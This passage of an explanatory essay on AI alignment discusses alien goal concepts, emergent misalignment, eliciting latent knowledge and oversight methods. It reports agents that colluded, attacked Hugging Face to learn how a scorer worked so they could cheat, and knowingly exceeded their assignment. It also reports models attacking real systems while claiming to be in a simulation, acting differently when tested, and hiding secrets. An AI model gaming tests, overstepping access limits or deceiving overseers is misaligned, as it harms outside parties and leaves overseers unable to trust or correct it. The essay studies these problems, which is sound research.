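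Recurrent depth creates the same temptation, since it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. A company that gave it up alone would take the whole loss, while everyone would share the benefit of safer AI. In the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki therefore suggests that laboratories agree on a first limit to development, based on perplexity and other measures, and go beyond it only after reaching a concrete milestone in safety monitoring. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. On a fixed sample of company code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

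Limiting perplexity makes sense if it drives silent reasoning, as the November study suggests. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. Laboratories also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores may not be comparable. OpenAI's rivals would also have to agree to a limit, including the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

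## Could a system's goals be built from concepts we do not share?

Developers read a model's reasoning mainly to find out what it is trying to do. They could understand every step of a disastrous plan and still approve it because they misunderstood its purpose. A system has a goal if it represents some outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to produce that outcome. Its concept of the outcome may differ from the one its developers had in mind.

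### From rewarded behaviour to an alien goal

Suppose a company trains a customer-service system by rewarding it whenever a customer gives a high rating. The reward depends only on behaviour, so training strengthens whatever inside the system produced that behaviour. A system could earn the reward by aiming to solve customers' problems or by aiming only for high ratings. As long as solved problems and high ratings go together, the company can't tell which goal the system has.

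The system also has to represent its goal using its own concepts. The company thinks of a customer as a person with a problem. The system might instead represent a customer as anything that sends messages and then leaves a rating, which would fit every customer in its training data. If it could later run a program that sent messages and left perfect ratings, the program would count as an ideal customer.

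In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because it helped our ancestors find energy, and so survive and pass on their genes. People ended up liking sweetness itself, and eventually invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be just as loosely connected to its training. They argue that a superintelligence with such preferences would probably kill everyone, because the futures it liked best would not include us.

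The comparison with evolution is good evidence that selecting for behaviour can produce a goal nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that the goal would involve concepts we do not share, since a liking for sweetness is easy to understand. Developers also have an advantage over evolution, because a language model already has a concept of helping someone when reinforcement learning begins, and training could build on it. Evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because none of them had the concept of a gene.

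In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if human concepts had no reliable translation into an AI's ontology. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would rely on its own conception of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that conception but needed fewer resources. Telling the AI to do what people mean would not help, because it would interpret the instruction through the same foreign concepts. A clever system would also realise that its goals would diverge from ours, which would give it a reason to hide them. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long in the system's internal language, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

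In the comments, Yudkowsky also questions whether current methods could reliably make an AI pursue the intended goal, even if the AI had a compact equivalent of it. Wentworth shares this doubt about training. A system can have a human concept without pursuing what the concept describes, so even if our concept of a good outcome were a natural latent, the system would not necessarily have that outcome as its goal.

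### How search magnifies a small disagreement

Suppose a system's concept of a good outcome agrees with ours in 99.9 per cent of cases. An auditor who checked 500 cases at random would have a 61 per cent chance of finding no disagreement, because 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Now suppose the system considers a million plans and carries out the one that scores highest by its own concept. The two concepts will disagree about roughly

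1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

of the plans. If the highest score belongs to one of these, the system will choose it, even though it judges the other 999,000 exactly as we would.

The danger grows with the number of plans. If every disputed plan is bad by our standards but outscores all the others, the chance that a search over *n* plans ends in a bad choice is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The probability is about 1 per cent for 10 plans, 63 per cent for 1,000, and almost 100 per cent for a million. The system's concept is the same in each case. A good record from a system that considers only a few plans is therefore weak evidence about a system that considers many.

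The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the disputed plans score highest. If they scored no better than the rest on average, a disputed plan would win only 0.1 per cent of the time, however many plans the system considered. Disagreements might also be confined to borderline cases. Two gardeners may disagree about whether a tall shrub is a tree but still choose the same oak as the best tree in the park.

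The danger comes from cases that fit the system's concept perfectly but barely fit ours. These can score highest because they are easier to produce than what we really want. For instance, if a system's concept of a contented person also covered a recording of one, it could produce millions of recordings with the resources needed to improve one real person's life. A search for weaknesses can find such rare errors, as it did with KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, which hardly affected ordinary games.

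### Values that depend on hidden facts

People could try to correct a system's goal by comparing possible outcomes and telling it which they prefer. Wentworth describes a difficulty with this in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Because the pictures do not show the genocide, the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without it.

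What people value is often a latent variable, which they can only infer. Let *U* be how good a world really is by a person's own standards and *X* what the person sees of it. The ranking reveals only

*E*[*U* | *X*],

the person's estimate of *U* after seeing *X*. An AI can raise this estimate by improving the world or by changing what the person sees. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* explains that an AI trained only on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of their values, so suffering they could not see would count as acceptable. For example, a system that ran a care home might find it cheaper to keep neglect off camera than to hire more nurses.

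This can happen even if the system and the person share every concept. The system may have an accurate concept of neglect and still have learned to aim for good footage. Getting a system to report such hidden facts honestly is a separate research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge.

The problem is harder when something a person cares about has no counterpart in the system's model. A physician in 1600 might have wanted to restore the balance of a patient's four humours. A system with modern medical knowledge would have no variable for humours, and it could not find the right balance by studying the patient more closely. It would have to work out what the physician would have wanted after learning that humours do not exist.

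### When a goal loses its reference

A system can face the same difficulty with its own goal, a problem Peter de Blanc analysed in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent may define its goal in terms of the states or objects in its model of the world. If it adopts a better model that lacks those states or objects, the goal is undefined until the agent finds a way to translate it into the new model.

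De Blanc considered building a map from the new model to the old one, choosing it so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. The map can be probabilistic. The agent then values each new state *s* by averaging over the old states *o* that might correspond to it:

*U*_new(*s*) = the sum over *o* of *P*(*o* | *s*) × *U*_old(*o*).

In a simplified example, a robot divides a corridor into four equal sections and assigns a value of 1 to the last section and 0 to the others. It then adopts a model with five equal sections. The new fifth section lies entirely within the old fourth, so its value is 1. A quarter of the new fourth section overlaps the old fourth, so its value is 0.25. The robot can continue towards the end of the corridor with its goal almost unchanged.

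Other changes force us to decide what a concept should mean. People once treated the end of breathing, heartbeat and brain function as a single event, death. Then ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and the old concept could not settle the question because it had never distinguished between the two. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive might discover many such distinctions, and it might not resolve them as we would. A goal could therefore begin in human concepts and later become alien to us, without any further training on the goal itself.

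But people's values often survive large changes in their picture of the world. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still want a table to eat at. The table still exists in the more detailed description, as a stable arrangement of atoms. Goals about such things should be easier to carry over to a new picture of the world than goals about something that turns out to be several things or not to exist.

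### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Some people argue for alien goals by counting. They say a trained system will probably have a goal its developers did not intend, because good behaviour in training is compatible with far more goals than the intended one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in their 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They were responding mainly to arguments that AI systems would pretend to be aligned during training, but their objection applies here too.

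They pointed out that the same reasoning implies neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network learns to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs, and a researcher then shows it 1,000 more. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would get about half of the new photographs right. Real networks do much better because training favours some solutions over others.

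Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is not evidence about which one training will produce. But their reply does not show that training favours the intended goal. The photographs in the second set resemble those in the first, while the worry about goals concerns unfamiliar situations and extreme searches. The reward may also fit an unintended goal better than the intended one. If customers sometimes give high ratings for flattery, a system that aims at ratings will get more reward than one that aims to solve problems. To predict a model's goals, researchers need to know which goals its training favours.

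### Goals borrowed from human characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn characters in pretraining, because they must represent people's aims and beliefs to predict their writing, and that later training selects the assistant from these characters. If this is right, dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

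The model treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the probability of a character changes roughly as

*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, character) × *P*(character).

This would explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming.

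Suppose a model initially gives a 99 per cent probability to a careful assistant character and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The careful assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent. One example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious character to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have provided it and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Researchers have found that requesting the insecure code during training prevents the broader misalignment.

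Evidence from inside models supports this explanation. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training seemed to have strengthened a character type that the model already represented.

Even a model's idea of a secret goal can come from human stories. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in making paperclips as the goal. Nothing in its training plausibly rewarded making paperclips, but that goal is a standard example in stories and arguments about AI takeover.

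Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a training error can produce a human kind of badness instead of an alien one. This is only partly reassuring, because narrow training changed the model far more broadly than its developers would have expected. Testers also recognised the new character because it expressed wishes they could understand, and they would have been less likely to notice a change that fitted no human type.

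### Could there be another agent behind the character?

Some people think the network is itself an agent playing the assistant character, and they often picture it as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network could drop the mask in an extreme situation and pursue goals that no human character would have. The opposite view is that the network is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

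Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the model learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole would pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it. Similarly, a model might learn to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching from a character who knows about them to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. No character would be lying, but the system would be withholding information. An inspector who looked only for a dishonest character would miss this, although the system's aim would be easy to describe.

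One experiment suggests that an assistant's preferences can also affect what it writes in the user's voice. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a probability problem about dice (heads) and planning to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

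Marks and colleagues think the result could mean either that the network has acquired preferences of its own or that the assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Outside conversations, trained assistants mostly continue text much as pretrained models do, which is evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view.

AlphaZero shows that a network can learn to pursue a goal without any human character to imitate. Language models start with such characters, and Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse them because this is simpler than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution's reuse of the same forelimb bones for different purposes. But they accept that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals unconnected to any character. This seems most likely for tasks unlike anything people do, such as interpreting genomic data directly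 or running hundreds of factories at once. In their experience, viewing assistants as characters was no less useful for predicting their behaviour during 2025, even though the amount of reinforcement learning grew substantially that year.

### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

Some evidence comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

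METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for doing so. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

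METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The categories could overlap:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

These are ordinary motives. A student who broke into an examiner's office to find out how to get away with cheating would have much the same aim. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A goal that people can fully understand was enough to cause the harm, so explaining it requires no alien concept.

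Some agents behaved in a less familiar way. They ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others cheat. People also make sacrifices for a group, but rarely for strangers they met a few hours earlier. An observer could still follow the agents' reasons.

METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and it did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence also comes mostly from what the agents wrote, and their accounts may leave out or misdescribe the causes of their actions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it explained how it did addition. A classifier with human categories would probably label a motive we have no name for as the nearest familiar one.

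The incident only partly fits the persona selection model. The agents were mainly trying to pass a test, as one might expect after extensive training on scored tasks, and do not seem to have been acting out resentment or a wish for power. A goal can therefore be easy to understand because it resembles the reward, whether or not it belongs to a human-like character.

### Can a human-like character survive further training?

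Pachocki distinguishes two broad ways to train a model to behave well. One rewards it for following a written set of principles. This works well on average, but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers and how well the model generalises from them. He notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a boundary against manipulating people but violated other boundaries. METR describes one such case, in which an agent asked the group whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first accepted the veto.

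The other approach relies on what the model learned in pretraining, for example by selecting a well-behaved character. Pachocki thinks further optimisation can erode such a character. If developers train a model with generally good thoughts to achieve very difficult objectives, it may learn motivated reasoning, reinterpreting those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

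During training, a model might often think "this is outside my task". If it then stops, it gets no reward. If it adds "but the task is impossible otherwise" and continues, it sometimes succeeds. Over many attempts, training strengthens the second pattern. The model still writes the same words about its limits, but it no longer stops when it writes them. It now uses the concept of a limit differently, and an overseer who relied on the words might not notice.

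This is a plausible way for a human-like character to develop goals that people would not endorse. Those goals could still be translatable into human concepts, since people make excuses too. But if the exceptions accumulated over a long period of training, the model's working concept of honesty or permission might become a long list of cases with no simple principle behind it.

### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

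In his 2025 essay *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have quite alien motives but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. He argues that a safe system needs to behave safely in the situations it will actually face, which includes refusing to seize power when it has the chance. He does not think it has to share our values so completely that we could trust it with unlimited power.

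A guide dog does not share its owner's concept of traffic law, but it can still stop reliably at the kerb. Similarly, an AI's concept of an unauthorised action might differ from ours in strange cases and still work in the ones that matter. In the earlier illustration, the system would look for an acceptable way to do a limited task instead of searching a million plans for the best possible world. It would reject any plan that involved deception or unauthorised access.

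The system's concepts of deception and authorisation would still have to apply correctly to new plans. Yudkowsky doubts that they would. He expects AI and humans to differ most on heavily reflective concepts, and he considers corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, to be one of them. One commenter on Wentworth's essay replies that a system must represent human values fairly explicitly to predict people well, because those values shape what people do. Another objects that what people say they value often differs from what their choices reveal.

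Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet than full agreement about values, and developers can test some of it directly. But a system with the right concepts can still fail such tests. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly recognised that the attack was out of scope but took part anyway.

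## What could people still oversee if the concepts could not be translated?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left written reasoning that showed investigators which limit they had ignored. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers a system that nobody could read in this way. He looks for one difference in belief that would turn his forecasts into Yudkowsky's, and settles on the natural abstraction hypothesis. He then asks which plans for safe AI could still work if the hypothesis failed completely and human concepts had no faithful translation into the system's ontology.

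### What fails without a translation

Giving a system our values would fail, because it cannot value something it has no way to represent. Following instructions would also fail, because the system would interpret them through its own categories. Corrigibility would fail too, unless it is so simple that almost any ontology can express it, which Wentworth describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. Interpretability tools, however good, would find only rough correlations between activations and human categories, and these would break down in unfamiliar cases. If human concepts cannot be translated, Wentworth finds a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe reasonable. If most of them can, all of these plans become possible.

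People can train an AI system by rating what it does, without understanding its concepts, but their ratings may not show what it has learned. Suppose the residents of a valley rate a system's irrigation plans by pressing a button. During training, their button presses correct the system whenever it predicts them wrongly, whatever concepts it uses. Officials later ask it for a thirty-year plan that residents would accept after long discussion. That discussion will never take place, so the system has to rely on its own idea of "residents" and "accept". It may have learned to predict the residents' judgment or only the electrical signal from the button, and either would have earned the same ratings. Officials could have people rate every decision, but they want the system partly for decisions too numerous or complicated for people to rate.

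Yudkowsky's position may have softened. In 2022 he described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but as one commenter pointed out, his 2024 reply to Wentworth allowed for some overlap with human concepts. Another commenter asked how large a difference must be to matter, since two people also mean slightly different things by "be helpful". The answer depends partly on how much power the system has, because a person can correct an assistant who misunderstands an instruction but may be unable to correct a system that acts faster and controls more.

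A system that predicts people well should also be able to predict whether the residents would call something acceptance. This is a good reason to expect human concepts somewhere inside it, but a system can model a concept without being guided by it. A con artist, for example, needs to know what a customer considers a fair price, and uses that knowledge to charge more. Developers might locate the concept and connect it to the process the system uses to choose plans. Wentworth mentions this approach, called retargeting the search, as one example of what gives him hope. Developers would still have to distinguish the system's concept of a good outcome from its concept of an outcome that people would call good.

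### The diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this last difficulty precise in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera would show if a proposed plan were carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief might take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft, even though the video does not show it.

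Developers could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They want the reporter to translate what the predictor represents, but it might instead work out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Reporter that simulates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
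| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training uses questions that people believe they can answer. In the first two cases, both reporters give the correct answer, so the data cannot distinguish them. In the third, a person who has been fooled will record "yes" as the correct answer, and training will penalise the translating reporter for correctly answering "no". The developers could stage the photograph trick themselves and label the example with the true answer. That would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the best-informed investigator the developers have. The second kind would fail only on tricks that the investigator could not detect, which are the ones that matter most.

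Developers might also penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than simulating a person. If the predictor has a single variable for the diamond's location, a reporter can just read it. If the predictor models the vault in categories that people lack, the translation may be very long, and simulating a person could be simpler, especially if the predictor already contains a good model of people. Skill at predicting people therefore makes both the translating reporter and the unwanted simulating reporter easier to build.

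Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising computing time. This might favour a reporter that translates, because it can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while a simulator has to work out what a person would infer. But they could describe cases in which translating would take longer. They rejected a proposal if they found any plausible case in which it failed, so their analysis shows that success is not guaranteed but leaves open whether ordinary training would usually produce a simulator.

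### What experiments have recovered

Researchers have tested smaller versions of the problem in which they know the right answers. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt mentioned a character called Bob. Probes could often find the right answer in the activations even when the model's output was wrong. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, but only 75 per cent when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The drop matters because overseers would have to train a reporter on questions they could answer and then rely on it for questions they couldn't.

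Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception in Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses, but they still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. They report that writing the first few words of a model's reply often got it to reveal the secret.

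*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a general-purpose reporter. The team trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. It could recover information that developers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the input, even though it had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 have some protection against reporting only what a person would believe, because such a description should reconstruct the activations poorly if it leaves out much of their content.

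An unplanned case from 2026 is closer to the diamond problem. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real organisations' systems. Pierucci and colleagues report that one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not. Clearer evidence did not reliably stop its attacks. Another model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic found weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal states or inconsistent with them. It warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone.

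Although people fully understand the question "Is this the real internet?", investigators who could examine the model's activations couldn't settle what the model had represented. The controlled experiments are more encouraging, but researchers planted the secrets and could describe them in ordinary words. None of these experiments tested whether a reporter could translate a distinction that people had no concept for.

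### Dangers that no category covers

Pierucci and colleagues consider familiar categories such as deception indispensable for safety tests, but argue that a category may describe an action well without describing its cause. They represent the process as

(observation, prior internal state, context) → *ξ* → action,

where *ξ* is an internal variable that may have no human equivalent. For example, testers might see a system resist shutdown and call this self-preservation. The resistance might actually depend on a combination of how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how much of the task remains. The label would predict the system's behaviour only while those conditions stayed similar to the tests.

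Even a familiar category such as test awareness can cover several things. Pierucci and colleagues review evidence that models can often distinguish a test from real use. Researchers can sometimes detect this distinction in a model's activations when the model barely mentions it. In one set of experiments, models behaved better when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase covert misbehaviour. Detecting a test, mentioning it and changing behaviour because of it can therefore vary separately, so an inspector who checks only one may miss the others.

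Oversight becomes harder when many agents interact. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "double opacity" for cases where there are too many exchanges to follow and people may not understand the agents' internal representations. In one incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, where later agents could find them. Investigators could read the posts, but a message's wording may not reveal the internal state it produces in the agent that receives it.

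Training agents together could make this worse, because it may change their concepts as well as their language. In work by Ohmer and colleagues that Pierucci and colleagues cite, a shared code changed how agents represented what they saw and made their representations more alike. A group of agents might therefore settle on concepts that suit their joint task but have no human equivalent. This is a hypothesis, but it gives overseers a reason to inspect agents after joint training as well as before. Using more varied agents may be a partial remedy, since it made agents in a simulated debate less likely to converge on a biased norm.

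### What each method requires people to understand

Translation can fail in either direction. Instructions and ratings depend on whether the system can represent human concepts, while monitoring depends on whether people can understand the system's concepts. A system might have every concept we need for an instruction and still base some decisions on concepts we lack. The table compares methods across the four grades of distance from human concepts, for cases where a danger depends on a distinction the system makes.

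| Method | What people must understand | Unnamed but easy to explain | Learnable with study | Too long to state | Beyond human grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What to ask for or forbid | Can mention it | Can mention it after study | Can give examples | Can mention only familiar effects |
| Ratings | Whether an outcome is good | Reliable once explained | Need trained raters | Possible case by case | May reward what looks good |
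| Debate | Each disputed step | Judge can follow | Judge needs training | Can focus on one entry or case | Fails if the dispute turns on it |
| Monitoring by category | What to look for | Can add the category | Specialists can define it | Software can apply the rule | Detects only familiar effects |
| Anomaly detection | What counts as normal | Flag is easy to explain | Flag needs expert review | Flag needs a case-by-case check | Flag has no full explanation |
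| Limits on access and resources | What the system can reach | Still apply | Still apply | Still apply | Still apply |
| Checking results | What counts as a correct result | Works with a precise test | Works with a precise test | Works with a precise test | Works with a precise test |

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. If one system makes a false claim, the other can direct the judge to the weakest step. This could help with a long lending formula, because the debaters might disagree about only one entry that the judge can check. But if a step depends on a concept the judge can't learn, the judge can only choose the more persuasive debater.

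Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought involves sorting the reasoning into categories, so a monitor needs both reasoning it can read and a category that fits. When people lack a suitable category, they can sometimes learn the machine's concept from examples, as the chess grandmasters apparently did.

Anomaly detection can be used even when people can't describe the danger they are looking for. A program learns what a system's activations or actions usually look like and flags departures from this. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, one such method gave a randomly chosen untruthful case a higher anomaly score than a truthful one about 95 per cent of the time. Such a detector can still produce too many false alarms. It might check a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches nine of these and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, reviewers will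 get about 1,009 flags, fewer than one in a hundred of them for a dangerous action. Reviewers who don't understand why the detector flagged an action will struggle to decide which flags to investigate. The detector may also miss a danger that was already common in the data it learned from.

Limits on access work whether or not anyone understands the system's concepts. Developers can restrict what a system may connect to, cap what it may spend, and require a person to approve actions that can't be undone. They can also suppress an internal pattern they can't interpret, if they have measured its effects. But they must understand the environment well enough to know that the limits hold. In both the Hugging Face and the Claude incidents, the systems could reach more than their developers believed. Limits also make a system less useful, and they don't stop people from acting on its bad advice.

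### Checking a proof without understanding it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A computer can check the proofs of some of these results, a safeguard that most AI output lacks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the families, or about 156, came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that makes this checking possible.

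Each step in a Lean proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are sound, a proof that passes establishes the theorem, no matter who wrote it or whether anyone understands it. The kernel checks only the written steps, so it could verify a proof that a model found using a concept no person can grasp.

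Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem states what mathematicians meant. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose someone translates the question into Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself from its divisors. The divisors of any number *n* above 1 include 1 and *n*, which already add up to more than *n*, so no number above 1 would count as perfect. Lean would then accept a very short proof that no odd perfect number above 1 exists, even though the original question would still be unanswered.

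A person therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains about an earlier OpenAI release. This is usually far easier than following the proof, but it requires understanding the definitions. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the new results.

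The other results still depend on expert review. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Some manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. This is evidence of poor writing rather than of concepts beyond human reach. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases.

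A theorem that nobody understands is also harder to build on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave both understanding and applying the ideas to AI models. In that case, checking would protect people from false theorems, but they would still depend on AI to find uses for the true ones.

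The officials choosing an irrigation plan have no equivalent of Lean. They can't define a good plan exactly, they don't know all the relevant facts, and the results may take thirty years to appear. Software could check whether a plan stays within budget or meets a target for crop yields, but a high-scoring plan might still ruin something nobody thought to measure.

People could use experiments to check results they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieved pain, because they could observe that it did. But unlike a drug, an AI model sometimes behaves differently because it is being tested. An experiment also covers only the outcomes that people choose to measure. Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. The abilities that improve fastest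 may therefore be the easiest to check, but companies will also want to use the systems for work that is harder to check.

### Who checks the translator?

AI systems could do much of the interpreting that people lack the time or ability to do. They could explain a distinction that has no name, teach one that takes study, or apply a rule too long for a person to use. If a concept were beyond human grasp, an honest AI interpreter could only report that no human description fits and predict how the concept would affect the system's behaviour. People could test these predictions, for example by suppressing the pattern that represents the concept and checking whether the behaviour changed as predicted.

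OpenAI's mathematical work illustrates which parts of translation people can safely delegate. For ten results released in August 2026, the model that found the proofs also translated them into Lean, according to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Delegating the translation of the proofs is low risk because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. The theorem statements are riskier to delegate, since a model that misinterpreted a problem when solving it could easily repeat the mistake when translating it.

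A translator of activations has no kernel to reject its errors. Developers can test it on secrets they planted, but it could pass and still fail on concepts they would never think to plant. As with the reporter in the diamond example, if developers reward translations that people find convincing, they may train a system to predict what people will believe.

Adding a second translator helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If half of each translator's errors come from a shared blind spot, both will be wrong in at least 2.5 per cent. Translators trained on the same human writing could well share such a blind spot, and their agreement would then be misleading. They might also both conceal something, especially if they are copies of the same model.

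A smaller, well-tested model might be easier to trust, but it may lack the concepts it needs to translate. Developers could use a series of models, each translating the concepts of a slightly stronger one. Each translation would be easier, but errors could accumulate. If each step preserved 99 per cent of the important distinctions and the losses were independent, ten steps would preserve only about 90 per cent. Developers would therefore need checks at every step, preferably tests of predicted behaviour that did not rely on another model's explanation.

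### What a safety case could rest on

Developers can combine these methods in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, Pachocki called for developers to build up safety cases for increasingly capable AI, writing that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". He wants today's voluntary commitments to become standards that companies must meet before continuing development, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. Companies would then need evidence of safety before scaling further, not only before releasing a product.

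He also explains why companies may resist waiting. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them to defend against other AI systems. He accepts that this need is real but warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

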